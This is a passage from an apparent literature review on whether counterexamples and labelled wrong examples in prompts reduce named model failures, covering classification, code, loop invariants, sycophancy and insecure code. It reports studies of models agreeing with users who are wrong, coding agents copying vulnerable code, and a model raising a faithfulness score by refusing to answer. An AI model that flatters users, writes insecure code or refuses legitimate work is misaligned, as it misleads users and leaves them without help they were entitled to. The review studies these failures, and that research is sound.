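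Prompting a model to give both a correct and a wrong answer beat step-by-step prompting on some tasks, including common-sense questions, where GPT-4 scored 83.5% against 78.3%. It did worse on tasks that require careful tracking. When GPT-4 had to follow four coin flips, it was right 33.2% of the time with this method and 98.6% with step-by-step reasoning.

Yao also checked by hand whether the answers labelled as wrong were wrong. They were wrong in 112 of 120 problems that the method solved. In 23 of 120 problems that it failed to solve, the answer labelled as wrong was correct, typically on yes-or-no questions. Anyone who used this method to generate counterexamples would therefore need to check them against a known answer.

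### Studies that count errors

None of the experiments with labelled wrong solutions measured whether a particular type of error became rarer. Chia and colleagues, Alazraki and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues all scored new solutions by their final answers. Yoshida and colleagues had already classified Llama's errors by hand, but they did not classify the errors that remained after they changed the prompt, citing the cost of annotation. Their results therefore can't show whether Llama overlooked fewer conditions in particular or just improved generally.

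In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) classified errors automatically. They collected 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models, had GPT-4o describe the errors in each, and used a clustering program to group the descriptions into 39 types. Misunderstanding what the problem asked for made up 11.9% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors and 4.8% of those of o1-mini, a later model. Sun and colleagues also report better performance when prompts include summaries of relevant errors, but they compare the counts of each error type only across models, not across prompts.

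An experiment could also count copying errors. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) examined 180 responses to prompts with ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations and sorted the errors into four categories, including one for information that the model had carried over from a demonstration into its answer to a new question. For a prompt that mixes correct and broken examples, the same method could separate answers that repeat a demonstrated mistake from answers that are wrong in other ways. In the cookie problem from Alazraki and colleagues, for instance, the mistake was to divide by the number of bags instead of multiplying. An experimenter could give the model new problems of that form and count how often it divides.

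Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement so far in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, a study of repeated attempts at the same problem. They put a model's previous wrong answer into the prompt and counted how often the model gave that answer again. It did so 62.8% of the time without feedback and 35.9% of the time with feedback on the previous answer. These are averages over two models with seven to eight billion parameters and three sets of mathematics and programming problems. The feedback was only a verdict of right or wrong in mathematics, but it included details of the failed tests in programming.

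This is direct evidence that marking an answer as wrong can make a model less likely to repeat it. But the models still repeated more than a third of the answers they had just been told were wrong, and the feedback concerned the same problem they were solving. Learning from a counterexample is harder, because the model must recognise the same type of mistake in a different problem.

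## Experiments on classification and recognition

In classification, a model chooses a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative", so researchers can count exactly which labels it confuses. This is much harder with wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Few researchers have used such counts to test deliberately broken examples. Most experiments use the model's own mistakes or show look-alike cases with their true labels.

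### Showing a model its own corrected mistakes

The clearest negative result comes from corrective in-context learning, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-J. The method works as follows:

1. The model labels a new text with the help of eight ordinary demonstrations.
2. It also labels each of the eight demonstration texts, using the other seven as demonstrations.
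3. A second prompt shows every demonstration text with the model's prediction and the true label. It ends with the new text and the prediction from step 1, and the model has to supply the correct label.

An invented prompt with a single demonstration would look like this:

```
Text: The battery died after two days.
Predicted label: positive
Correct label: negative

Text: The screen is bright and sharp.
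Predicted label: positive
Correct label:
```

As the number of misclassified texts among the eight grew, this prompt fell further behind an ordinary one with true labels only. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. These are Llama's averages over the 17 datasets:

| Misclassified texts among the eight | True labels only | Predictions and true labels |
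|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| 2 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| 4 | 64.7 | 61.5 |
| 6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |
| 8 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

Results on single datasets suggest that Llama did badly because it reversed its first predictions. On a balanced set of customer reviews with two labels, it scored 91.1 when the prompt showed eight misclassified texts with only their true labels, but 8.0 when the prompt also showed the predictions. Guessing would have scored about 50. A model that always reversed its first prediction would be right only when that prediction was wrong, or about 9% of the time, which is very close to Llama's score. Two sets of film reviews show the same pattern, with scores of 12.9 and 14.8.

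Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confused the models. When all eight demonstrations were corrections, however, Llama seems to have learned from them that the predicted label is always wrong, although it was right for most new texts. A prompt full of corrected mistakes therefore also implies a rate of mistakes. A realistic share of corrections would avoid this problem, but on the customer reviews it would be less than one in eight, and Llama gained nothing from so few.

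Some results on DBpedia, which has 14 labels, were exceptions. Llama's score rose from 81.6 to 86.6 when the prompt showed six corrected mistakes, and Qwen's rose from 74.1 to 81.4 with four. Rejecting the first prediction still leaves 13 possible labels, so the models may have had to consider the text again. With eight corrections, both models' scores collapsed on this dataset too.

In the column for true labels, hard cases did not help either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense had expected that texts the model misclassified would clarify the boundaries between labels, but Llama's average fell slightly as the number of such texts grew. Across all four models, a test for differences between the five conditions gave a p-value of 0.02, which is not significant at the 1% level they used. It would be significant at the 5% level that many researchers accept, but Llama's change would still be a decline.

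### Look-alikes with different labels

In classification, a near miss is an example that closely resembles the test input but has a different label. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested whether a near miss in the prompt would lead the models to repeat its label. One task was to decide whether a sentence contained an adjective. For the test sentence "The unattractive electrician at those hills is Mitchell", the near miss was the same sentence without "unattractive", labelled "no".

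The look-alikes usually helped the models and did not mislead them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on this task and on a second task, which was to find irregular past-tense verbs.

| Demonstrations | Adjective, GPT-3.5 | Adjective, GPT-4 | Irregular verb, GPT-3.5 | Irregular verb, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 81 | 63 | 82 |
| One look-alike | 100 | 99 | 91 | 96 |
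| 16 random examples | 81 | 97 | 56 | 89 |
| 16 random examples and one look-alike | 92 | 100 | 86 | 94 |

One look-alike did better than 16 random examples in every column. But its label was always the opposite of the right answer, so a model could have scored 100% just by giving the opposite label. Ruling this out would take a second set of look-alikes with the same label as the test sentence. The method is also impractical, because choosing a look-alike with a different label requires knowing the right answer.

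A later method, CIRCLES, finds look-alikes without knowing the answer. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning*, designed it for models that answer questions about images:

1. The model lists the features that decide the answer, such as the pattern on a bird's belly.
2. It suggests a different value for a feature, such as a plain belly, and describes the image with only that feature changed.
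3. A program searches a labelled collection for images that match the description.
4. The prompt shows 16 of these images and the 16 images most similar to the original, all with their true labels.

In the paper's example, the search for a bird with a plain belly finds pine warblers. These are members of the negative class rather than counterexamples, because each bird is labeled with its correct name.

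Xiong and colleagues compared CIRCLES with a prompt that contained the 32 most similar images. On CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, CIRCLES raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 65.4% to 72.0% and that of Qwen2.5-VL 3B from 72.3% to 74.9%. The larger Gemma model gained 0.7 points, and the larger Qwen model gained almost nothing. Both prompts had 32 demonstrations, so the gains did not come from a longer prompt. However, similarity mattered far more than the changed features, since Gemma 3 4B scored only 10.0% with 32 random images, compared with 65.4% with the 32 most similar ones.

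The look-alikes were more useful when similar images were scarce. After Xiong and colleagues removed three quarters of the labelled bird images, the relative advantage of CIRCLES grew from 10% to 16% with Gemma 3 4B and from 1% to 4% with the 12B version.

### Retrieving the model's past mistakes

Zhao and Yu's method, SMILE, replaces this search with a simpler one that looks up past mistakes similar to the model's likely error. For naming a species, the prompt has eight similar images followed by four past mistakes. For open-ended questions, it has 12 similar images and eight past mistakes.

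SMILE scored an average of 3.09 points higher than CIRCLES over four models and four datasets, with 12 to 20 demonstrations instead of 32. The gains differed widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Average gain over CIRCLES |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | Name the bird species | 0.6 |
| Flowers | Name the flower species | 1.3 |
| OK-VQA | Answer questions that need outside knowledge | 3.6 |
| VizWiz | Answer questions from blind photographers | 6.9 |

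More than half of the total gain comes from VizWiz, where the comparison is least even. About a third of its questions have no answer in the image. For this dataset, SMILE has an extra rule that changes the model's answer to "unanswerable" if at least half of the demonstrations have that label. It also labels each demonstration with the most common human answer instead of the first. Zhao and Yu took the scores for CIRCLES from the earlier paper instead of running it with these changes. Without VizWiz, the average gain is 1.8 points.

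#### Which errors repeat

SMILE relies on models repeating their mistakes. Zhao and Yu checked whether Qwen2.5-VL 7B does this by recording pairs of true and predicted answers, such as a song sparrow that the model called a fox sparrow. On CUB, 94.2% of its errors on new images repeated a pair from the labelled collection. On OK-VQA, only 3.0% did, partly because the model can express the same mistake in many ways. Its wrong answers there were still closer in meaning to the right answer than random answers were.

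It may seem odd that SMILE gained least where errors repeated most. The results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B with different parts of the method suggest why:

| Demonstrations | CUB | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 33.3 |
| Similar images | 81.2 | 43.2 |
| Similar images and random past mistakes | 81.2 | 42.9 |
| Similar images and past mistakes with exactly the same wrong answer | 82.3 | 40.5 |
| Similar images and past mistakes with a wrong answer of similar meaning | 82.6 | 47.8 |

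On CUB, similar images provided nearly all of the improvement, and past mistakes added little. On OK-VQA, the result depended heavily on how the mistakes were chosen, and requiring an identical wrong answer made the model perform worse than it did with similar images alone.

#### Whether hard cases are better demonstrations

Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL 7B misidentified 4,881 of the 5,994 labelled bird images in CUB, including every image of 77 of the 200 species. Most of the collection therefore counted as past mistakes, and so as hard.

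Zhao and Yu tested the two groups separately by retrieving similar images only from the hard ones or only from the easy ones. The hard images gave an accuracy of 80.3% and the easy ones 46.1%, but the easy group had no images of those 77 species. For species with at least four images in each group, the easy images did better, at 92.4% against 83.3%. With at least 12 in each group, the gap widened to 96.1% against 78.4%. The hard images were valuable because they were often the only ones showing the right species.

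Mistakes made by a different model could also work. Zhao and Yu swapped the stores of past mistakes between five models. On CUB, another model's mistakes worked better than the model's own in 12 of 20 swaps. On OK-VQA they worked worse in 16 of 20, and the average drop over all 20 swaps was 0.7 points.

To see how the past mistakes affected the answer, Zhao and Yu plotted which parts of the new image the model attended to just before answering. In their examples, adding the past mistakes moved attention from distracting areas to the feature that separated the two likely answers, and the model's answer changed from wrong to right. This is consistent with the mistakes providing a useful contrast, but a few plots can't show how often this happens. The heading that calls the images "tricky" could also have contributed. The experiments didn't test its effect, because they varied the images under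 it but not its wording.

### Why the two results differ

SMILE and corrective in-context learning both use a model's mistakes, but SMILE helped and corrective in-context learning did harm. The most important difference is probably that the corrective prompt shows the model wrong answers and SMILE never does, although the corrective prompt also changed the task.

In both studies, hard cases chosen without regard to the new input helped neither Qwen2.5-VL 7B nor the text models. SMILE improved results on OK-VQA only when it matched the mistakes to the error the model was likely to make on the new question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense did not try this matching.

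No experiment varies only whether the inputs are images or text, so the effect of that difference is unclear. Llama already classified customer reviews well with ordinary demonstrations, while Qwen2.5-VL 7B could name few of the birds until it saw labelled examples. A hard case can supply the name of an unfamiliar species, but examples are hardly needed to teach a text model what "negative" means. Researchers would still need to retrieve past mistakes for each new text and run the same prompt with and without the wrong labels.

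#### Fixed and retrieved examples in text and code

Hannan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, compared two ways of choosing examples for finding security flaws in code. The first used the same examples in every prompt, which were programs the model had misjudged, shown with their true labels. The second retrieved the programs most similar to the one being checked. They tested the methods separately and combined on three models, including GPT-5-mini.

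The fixed set pushed the models towards answering "vulnerable". This may be because a model that usually misses flaws makes most of its mistakes on vulnerable programs, so the answer in most of the demonstrations would be "yes". This would resemble Llama's problem with the corrected labels, since choosing examples that a model got wrong can create a pattern that does not hold for new inputs. Retrieving similar programs improved some results, and the combinations were generally more balanced. Careful selection helped with Python and JavaScript but made little difference for C and C++.

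*Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* provides a more direct comparison between showing wrong answers and using them only for retrieval. Its seven datasets test reasoning rather than classification. For each new question, a program found a similar question that GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered wrongly. One prompt showed that wrong answer and told the model to avoid its mistakes. The proposed method instead used the failed question to find a similar one that the model had answered correctly, and showed only the correct answer. Each prompt with demonstrations had two of them:

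| Demonstrations | Average accuracy over seven datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 74.4 |
| Two random correct answers | 79.5 |
| Two correct answers to similar questions | 76.6 |
| One correct and one wrong answer to similar questions | 75.1 |
| One correct answer to a similar question, one found through a mistake | 80.3 |
| Two correct answers found through mistakes | 80.8 |

On all seven datasets, the prompt with a wrong answer scored lower than the one with two random correct answers. The wrong answer was a weak form of counterexample, because it replaced a correct demonstration and was not paired with the right answer to the same question. The advantage of searching through mistakes is also uncertain. The best prompt beat random correct answers by 1.3 points on average, but most of that gain came from one task, joining the last letters of words.

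### Recognising algorithms and faulty patches

With code, researchers have compared positive examples, negative examples and mixtures of the two. Neumüller and colleagues did this for recognising algorithms, with look-alikes such as linear search when the target was binary search. The F1 scores for their three models were:

| Demonstrations | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
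| None | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Two negative | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Two positive | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Two of each | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Four of each | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Negative examples alone worked better than no examples, but positive examples worked better still. Adding two negatives to two positives changed the scores by no more than 0.01. Neumüller and colleagues recommend two positive examples, since each further example makes the model slower.

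Look-alike counterexamples should mainly reduce false alarms, such as calling a selection sort a bubble sort. The study does not count false alarms separately, but precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, partly reflects them. With two negative examples added to two positive ones, precision rose from 0.73 to 0.77 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.72 to 0.73 for Llama, but fell from 0.82 to 0.75 for Mixtral. Neumüller and colleagues chose the cut-off on the rating scale that gave each prompt its best F1 score. GPT-4o mini's cut-off was stricter with the mixed prompt, so its gain may not come from the examples.

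Mixed examples worked somewhat better for judging patches, which are proposed bug fixes. *CL4SE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software engineering, tested five models on 2,274 plausible-looking patches for Java programs, of which 1,105 were faulty. The prompts showed a correct patch, a faulty patch, both or neither. Because the task is to judge patches, a faulty patch labelled as faulty belongs to the negative class and is not a counterexample.

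The table gives averages over the five models. Its last column follows from the precision and recall that Hu and colleagues report.

| Patches shown | Accuracy | Correct patches accepted | Faulty patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 35.1% | 3.2% |
| One faulty | 68.8% | 42.6% | 3.6% |
| One correct | 71.4% | 48.5% | 4.5% |
| One of each | 73.2% | 52.6% | 5.0% |

The mixed prompt gave every model its highest accuracy, on average 1.8 points above the prompt with one correct patch. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of example complement each other. But the mixed prompt also contained one more example, and they did not test a prompt with two correct patches, so the gain could come from the extra example.

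Unexpectedly, adding the faulty example to the correct one also led four of the five models to accept more faulty patches. Only GPT-Oss-120B accepted fewer. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 25 faulty patches with no examples, 56 with a correct one and 79 with both. Overall accuracy still improved because the models had been rejecting most of the correct patches and became less strict. On average, the prompt with the highest accuracy was the worst of the four for keeping faulty patches out of a program.

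Some of the improvement may also come from differences in style rather than correctness. Human developers wrote 965 of the 1,169 correct patches, while automatic repair tools generated all the faulty ones. One patch of each kind could show a model these differences, and a test on patches from a single source would remove that clue.

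## Experiments that count a named failure in generated code and text

A program can often check generated code or text for one particular fault, such as a missing word, which makes the targeted failure rate much easier to measure. Few researchers have measured it for prompts that include labelled wrong outputs. Most experiments either count the fault but use another kind of example, or use counterexamples but record only whether the whole output was right.

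### Leaving out a required word

*Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (Gao and Das, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. In one task, the model had to write a sentence containing five words picked at random from questions on a cooking forum. A program counted the sentence as a success only if it contained all five words, so the failure is an omission, like the missing room number in the appointment reminders.

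The counterexamples were sentences in which the model itself had left out a word. Each contrastive prompt showed one successful sentence and one failed one, and labelled which was better. In some versions, the model also had to analyse the difference before writing the new sentence. The table gives the percentage of sentences with a missing word.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
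| No examples | 25.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 |
| One correct sentence | 24.0 | 20.0 | 13.0 |
| Two correct sentences | 22.8 | 19.0 | 10.0 |
| One correct and one failed sentence | 19.9 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| The model's analysis of the pair, without the pair | 21.0 | 16.0 | 9.7 |
| The pair and the analysis | 17.0 | 12.8 | 5.7 |

Adding a failed sentence to a correct one lowered the omission rate by 4 to 7 percentage points. It also worked better than adding a second correct sentence, which lengthens the prompt about as much, but that advantage is small. If the results come from 500 independent sentences per prompt, GPT-4's gain of 2.3 points has a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 6 points, and ChatGPT's gain of 5.6 points has one of about 1 to 10. But all three models improved, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

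The program checked only whether the five words appeared, so a bare list of them would have passed. Gao and Das do not report whether the sentences became longer or less natural. The models they tested are now several generations old.

Most of the paper is about unwanted styles, where a "negative" example is a reply that people liked less rather than one that breaks a rule. In one test, ChatGPT had written concise and detailed versions of the same answers, and GPT-4 had to match the preferred style. GPT-4 scored 0.880 for similarity to the reference answers when given two preferred answers, 0.888 with one pair of preferred and less preferred answers, and 0.919 with a pair and an analysis. When the styles were funny and serious, the pair alone scored slightly lower than two preferred answers (0.844 against 0.846). These scores don't measure whether an unwanted trait, such as wordiness, became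 less common.

In the style experiments, counterexamples taken from a model's own replies worked about as well as the lowest-rated human replies, and sometimes better. Gao and Das suggest that people often vote a reply down because it is rude, which ChatGPT rarely is. ChatGPT's own replies do show the impersonal style it should avoid.

### Loop invariants

A loop invariant is a statement about a program's variables that is true before a loop starts and after every pass through it. If it also guarantees the right result when the loop ends, programmers can use it to prove that the program is correct.

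Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, asked GPT-4o and Mistral-large for loop invariants for 210 problems. Each model made 50 attempts at each problem and solved it if the proof tool Z3 accepted at least one. For prompts with examples, a program retrieved structurally similar problems from the same dataset. A correct example showed a valid invariant for the retrieved problem, a counterexample showed an invalid one with Z3's reason for rejecting it, and a mixed example showed both.

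In one of the printed examples, *x* and *y* start equal and the loop adds 1 to each until *x* reaches 1,024. The correct invariant is *x* = *y* and the wrong one is *x* > *y*. The wrong invariant is false at the start and doesn't guarantee the result at the end, so it breaks two of the three conditions instead of isolating one.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o | Mistral-large |
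|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 21 |
| Correct only | 76 | 73 |
| Counterexamples only | 34 | 23 |
| Both | 71 | 68 |

Counterexamples alone were about as useful as no examples, and in the paper's table, adding them to correct examples lowered both models' scores by five points. The table gives GPT-4o 71% with both kinds of example, but the text gives 61%. The table's figure is plausible because Mistral-large also fell by five points. The counterexamples did not help under either figure, but a fall of five points is only about ten problems and could be chance, while a fall of 15 points would be hard to explain that way.

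One of GPT-4o's failures looks like copying. The counterexample in the prompt was "*x* ≤ 11 and *y* = 10 − *x*", and GPT-4o answered "*x* ≤ 101 and *y* > 101 − *x*". The right answer, that *x* lies between 1 and 101, does not involve *y*. Akhond and colleagues interpret this case differently. They think counterexamples steer a model away from some wrong patterns but cannot lead it to the right one, because there are so many possible wrong invariants. Both explanations could be true, and one case is not enough to choose between them.

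#### Whether the correct examples contained the answer

The correct examples may have done so well because some of the retrieved problems were almost identical to the new ones. In the pair that Akhond and colleagues use to illustrate their retrieval method, both loops start with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 and take the same steps. They differ only in what must be true when the loop ends, which is *x* = 0 in the retrieved problem and *x* ≠ 1 in the new one. An invariant that guarantees *x* = 0 also guarantees *x* ≠ 1, so a model could solve the new problem by copying any correct answer to the retrieved one.

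The paper does not report how common such near-duplicates were. It also tested a second retrieval method, which compared the meaning of the problems as text and, in the same illustration, picked a clearly different loop. With ten attempts per problem, GPT-4o solved 43% with this method and 61% with the structural one. With 50 attempts, it solved 72% and 76%. Near-duplicates may have helped a lot when the model had few attempts, but they probably don't account for most of the gain over the 40% that GPT-4o solved without examples, unless the second method also found many of them.

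Retrieved problems whose answers solve the new problem also bias the comparison against counterexamples. If the correct example already contains the answer, a wrong invariant beside it adds little and can still distract the model. A better test would exclude these problems.

#### Written instructions and repairs

Written instructions improved scores more than counterexamples alone. A list of steps and rules for finding an invariant raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 49% and Mistral-large's from 21% to 31%.

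Akhond and colleagues also tested whether the models could use feedback on their own wrong invariants. When the prompt included the condition that had failed, GPT-4o repaired 6% of 420 invariants and Mistral-large repaired 4%. Adding the specific values that broke the condition raised these rates to 16% and 7%. In one case, a model was told that its invariant failed for *n* = −1. It corrected the invariant for that value, but the new version failed for *n* = −2, and the model eventually returned to its first answer. An explanation that gives only a failing case can lead to a very narrow correction, so it is probably worth including the general rule as well.

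Z3 reports which of the three conditions an invariant breaks, so the researchers could have counted each kind of failure under each prompt. They report only whether the models solved the problems. Counterexamples did not improve overall success, but the experiment does not show whether the models made the specific faults in those counterexamples less often.

### Inputs that a program should reject

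Programmers use the word "contract" for the stated conditions that a program's inputs must meet. A function that removes a character from a piece of text, for example, might have to reject a number. Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Respect Contracts?*, counted how often generated code failed to enforce such conditions. Their framework, PACT, compares two prompts for the same programming exercise:

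- a description of the task that also states the conditions in words
- the same description with one test added for each condition, showing an input that breaks it and the error that the code should raise

In one exercise, the function had to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Given only the description, a DeepSeek model wrote code that checked the lengths of the inputs but not whether they were strings. The longer prompt included a call with the numbers 2.0 and 3.0, followed by the message "invalid input". With this prompt, the model's code checked both the lengths and whether the inputs were strings.

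These tests pair each bad input with the right response, so they are correct examples of error handling. A counterexample would be code that accepts 2.0, labelled as wrong.

Lim and colleagues tested four models with 12 to 15 billion parameters on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. In the table, "enforced" is the percentage of required conditions that the code enforced when a test broke them. "Correct" is the percentage of programs that worked on valid inputs at the first attempt.

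| Exercises and model | Enforced: description | Enforced: with tests | Correct: description | Correct: with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Gemma 3 | 24.9 | 91.0 | 84.4 | 82.9 |
| HumanEval+, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 44.1 | 79.3 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3 | 28.0 | 87.8 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| HumanEval+, Phi-4 | 52.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 | 67.1 |
| MBPP+, Gemma 3 | 58.0 | 95.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
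| MBPP+, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 64.2 | 86.7 | 62.5 | 60.2 |
| MBPP+, Qwen3 | 70.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| MBPP+, Phi-4 | 67.3 | 74.9 | 64.9 | 63.8 |

On average, the share of conditions that the code failed to enforce fell from 48.7% to 15.0%. This is one of the largest reductions in a named failure from any change to a prompt. The baseline already stated the conditions in words, so concrete cases can add a lot to a written rule.

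The share of correct programs fell by an average of only 1.6 points across the eight comparisons, but it fell in six of them. In one exercise, the code had to square the numbers at every third position in a list and cube those at every fourth, with squaring taking priority where the two overlapped. When given the tests, a model added the missing input checks but left the numbers at the overlapping positions unchanged, although it had handled them correctly with the description alone.

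Two stricter measures improved less. Lim and colleagues compared the checks written in the code with the required conditions:

- recall = (required conditions with an equivalent check in the code) / (all required conditions)
- precision = (checks in the code that match a required condition) / (all checks in the code)

Recall rose by an average of 11.3 points, to 28.7%, and precision by 9.4 points. The code enforced 85% of the conditions when tests violated them, so it must often have rejected bad inputs through checks that differed from the required ones.

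The experiment does not show why the tests helped. They spelled out some conditions that had been left unstated and gave the exact form of the error. The paper also does not describe a separate set of tests for scoring, so the tests in the prompt may also have been used to score the results. A comparison prompt with the same number of tests, all on valid inputs, would have shown how much of the gain came from the bad inputs.

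### Corrected failures as demonstrations

An author can correct a failure and show only the result, rather than showing the failure with a label. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *When Thinking Fails* with instructions that models break when they reason step by step. Reasoning led some models to focus on an answer's content and break a word limit, or to add a helpful comment that broke a rule against commas.

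The researchers rewrote the reasoning and answers in typical failures to meet every constraint. They put four of these corrected cases in the prompt for IFEval, a set of 541 requests whose constraints a program can check. The baseline was step-by-step reasoning without demonstrations.

The results varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 87.4% of the constraints, up from 79.5%, and Qwen2.5 7B met 63.4%, up from 57.7%. But Llama 3.1 70B fell from 77.3% to 44.5%, and three smaller Llama models and Mixtral each lost between 22 and 28 points. Li and colleagues describe the method's improvements as "modest", but the average over the 13 models in their table fell from 58.2% to 49.3%.

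They suggest that four examples were too few and that examples based on certain models' outputs may not suit others. Neither explanation easily accounts for losses of more than 20 points. Some models may have followed the constraints in the demonstrations instead of those in the new request. Llama 3.1 70B gained 6.6 points on ComplexBench, which has more complicated instructions and was tested with different demonstrations. Its loss on IFEval may therefore be due more to the examples used there than to demonstrations in general.

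The program could have counted broken word limits and forbidden commas separately, but the published scores combine all constraints, so they do not show whether the failures that motivated the demonstrations became rarer while others increased. The prompts contained no labelled wrong answers, so the losses show that demonstrations can do harm even when everything in them is correct.

#### Candid and flattering replies

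Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) mainly studies changing a model's internal activity, but it includes prompts with demonstrations as a comparison. In each multiple-choice question, the user suggested a wrong answer. A program counted how often the model chose the suggested answer, the right answer or something else.

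In some demonstrations, the user suggested a wrong answer and the model gave the right one. In the others, the user was right and the model agreed and gave reasons. The table gives averages over three datasets and three models with seven to nine billion parameters.

| Demonstrations | Chose the user's wrong answer | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 41.3% |
| Three candid corrections | 42.1% | 46.8% |
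| Eight candid corrections | 46.3% | 44.6% |
| Three justified agreements | 39.6% | 50.5% |
| Eight justified agreements | 37.1% | 52.3% |

Both kinds of demonstration reduced sycophancy, but the justified agreements reduced it more, even though they never showed the model contradicting anyone. The models may have learned to work through the question before answering. If so, the benefit came from the reasoning in the demonstrations and had little to do with the failure they were meant to prevent.

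On mathematics questions, three candid corrections in the prompt did not change Llama 3.1 8B's sycophancy rate of 15.9%, but they lowered its share of right answers from 56.8% to 38.6%. The model gave more wrong answers that the user had not suggested, which a count of sycophantic answers alone would have missed.

The individual results are unreliable because the paper's baselines are inconsistent. Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5 7B chose the user's answer on 81.9% of one dataset's questions in this comparison, but on about 43% of them elsewhere in the paper. None of the prompts showed a flattering answer labelled as wrong, so the experiment does not test the effect of such counterexamples.

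### Insecure code

Security is a good subject for this kind of experiment because a successful attack proves that a program has a particular weakness. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested the simplest remedy, a written instruction to follow good security practice, by having five models write code for 50 prompts with and without it. On average, the instruction reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 66% to 58%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose by one program, from 68% to 70%. Memory allocation errors were about as common with the instruction as without it, although it specifically warned about integer overflow, a related problem in which a number is too large for the space reserved for it.

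*SoK* (2025), a review of security in AI programming tools, includes an experiment that gave models the same instructions with either a vulnerable piece of code or its patched version. The vulnerable code did not significantly increase how often the models reproduced the weakness, and the patched code did not reduce it.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found a clear effect with much newer models. They tested coding agents, which can explore a project, edit its files and run programs. In each of 96 tasks, the agent had to write a web application in a project that already contained up to five others. They prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing application, which differed only in security patches. Nothing in the project labeled the insecure versions as insecure, and the agent did not need the existing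 applications for its task.

Existing insecure applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty project, while existing secure applications raised it by 4.4 points. The effect was far larger in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to fill in missing code and similar code existed elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the security weakness in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure. The average gap across five agents was 35.4 points.

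These results may be compatible with the null result in *SoK*. That experiment used a single example, whereas Sun and colleagues found that the effect in web applications grew as they went from one existing application to five. A small experiment could easily miss an effect of a few points. The larger effect appeared when the agents had to rely on the surrounding code.

#### What carried over

The agents mostly reproduced the kind of weakness they had seen. When the weaknesses in the existing applications could not occur in the new one, the changes were small and inconsistent. Sun and colleagues also introduced one kind of weakness at a time and found the clearest increases in that same kind, such as poorly protected passwords. This is good evidence that the agents copied specific patterns, because general carelessness would have produced other weaknesses too.

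Telling the agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it helped only in part. In the C and C++ tasks, this warning and a general reminder about security each narrowed the gap between secure and insecure projects for every agent, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. In the web applications, the warning brought Claude Opus 5 back to its level in an empty project but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

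The warning also reduced the benefit of secure code, compared with an instruction to follow the existing style. It apparently made the agents rely less on all existing code, secure or not. A label on a particular piece of code might avoid this problem by identifying which code to distrust.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the weakness in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A counterexample that explained the weakness would often give such an agent no new information, but it might still help by making the agent check for the weakness while writing.

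The study could have tested this, because it had an insecure and a patched version of every web application. But each project contained only one version of each application, without a label. The closest evidence is earlier work that Sun and colleagues cite. In that work, models reproduced faults from commented-out code, which a programmer has disabled but left in the file. Telling the models to ignore the disabled code only partly reduced the problem. That agrees with the weak effect of warnings in fine-tuning, although the two methods work differently.

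### Fewer errors because of fewer answers

A model can also avoid a named failure by doing less. For unsupported claims, the closest evidence comes from a study of a written instruction without examples. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested models on finding facts in long documents, with and without an instruction not to make anything up. The instruction brought most models close to a perfect score for faithfulness, which measured whether they recognised that information was missing.

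ChatGPT-5-mini's high faithfulness score was misleading. In the conditions where it scored highest, the model was refusing to answer, so it found none of the facts that were in the document. Counterexamples could also raise a model's score by making it claim less, since a summary with no claims has no unsupported ones. An experiment that uses supported and unsupported claims as examples would therefore need to count how many supported claims the model still makes.

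### Which experiments isolate the counterexample

The table compares six of the experiments by what they counted. The figures are failure rates unless marked as points.

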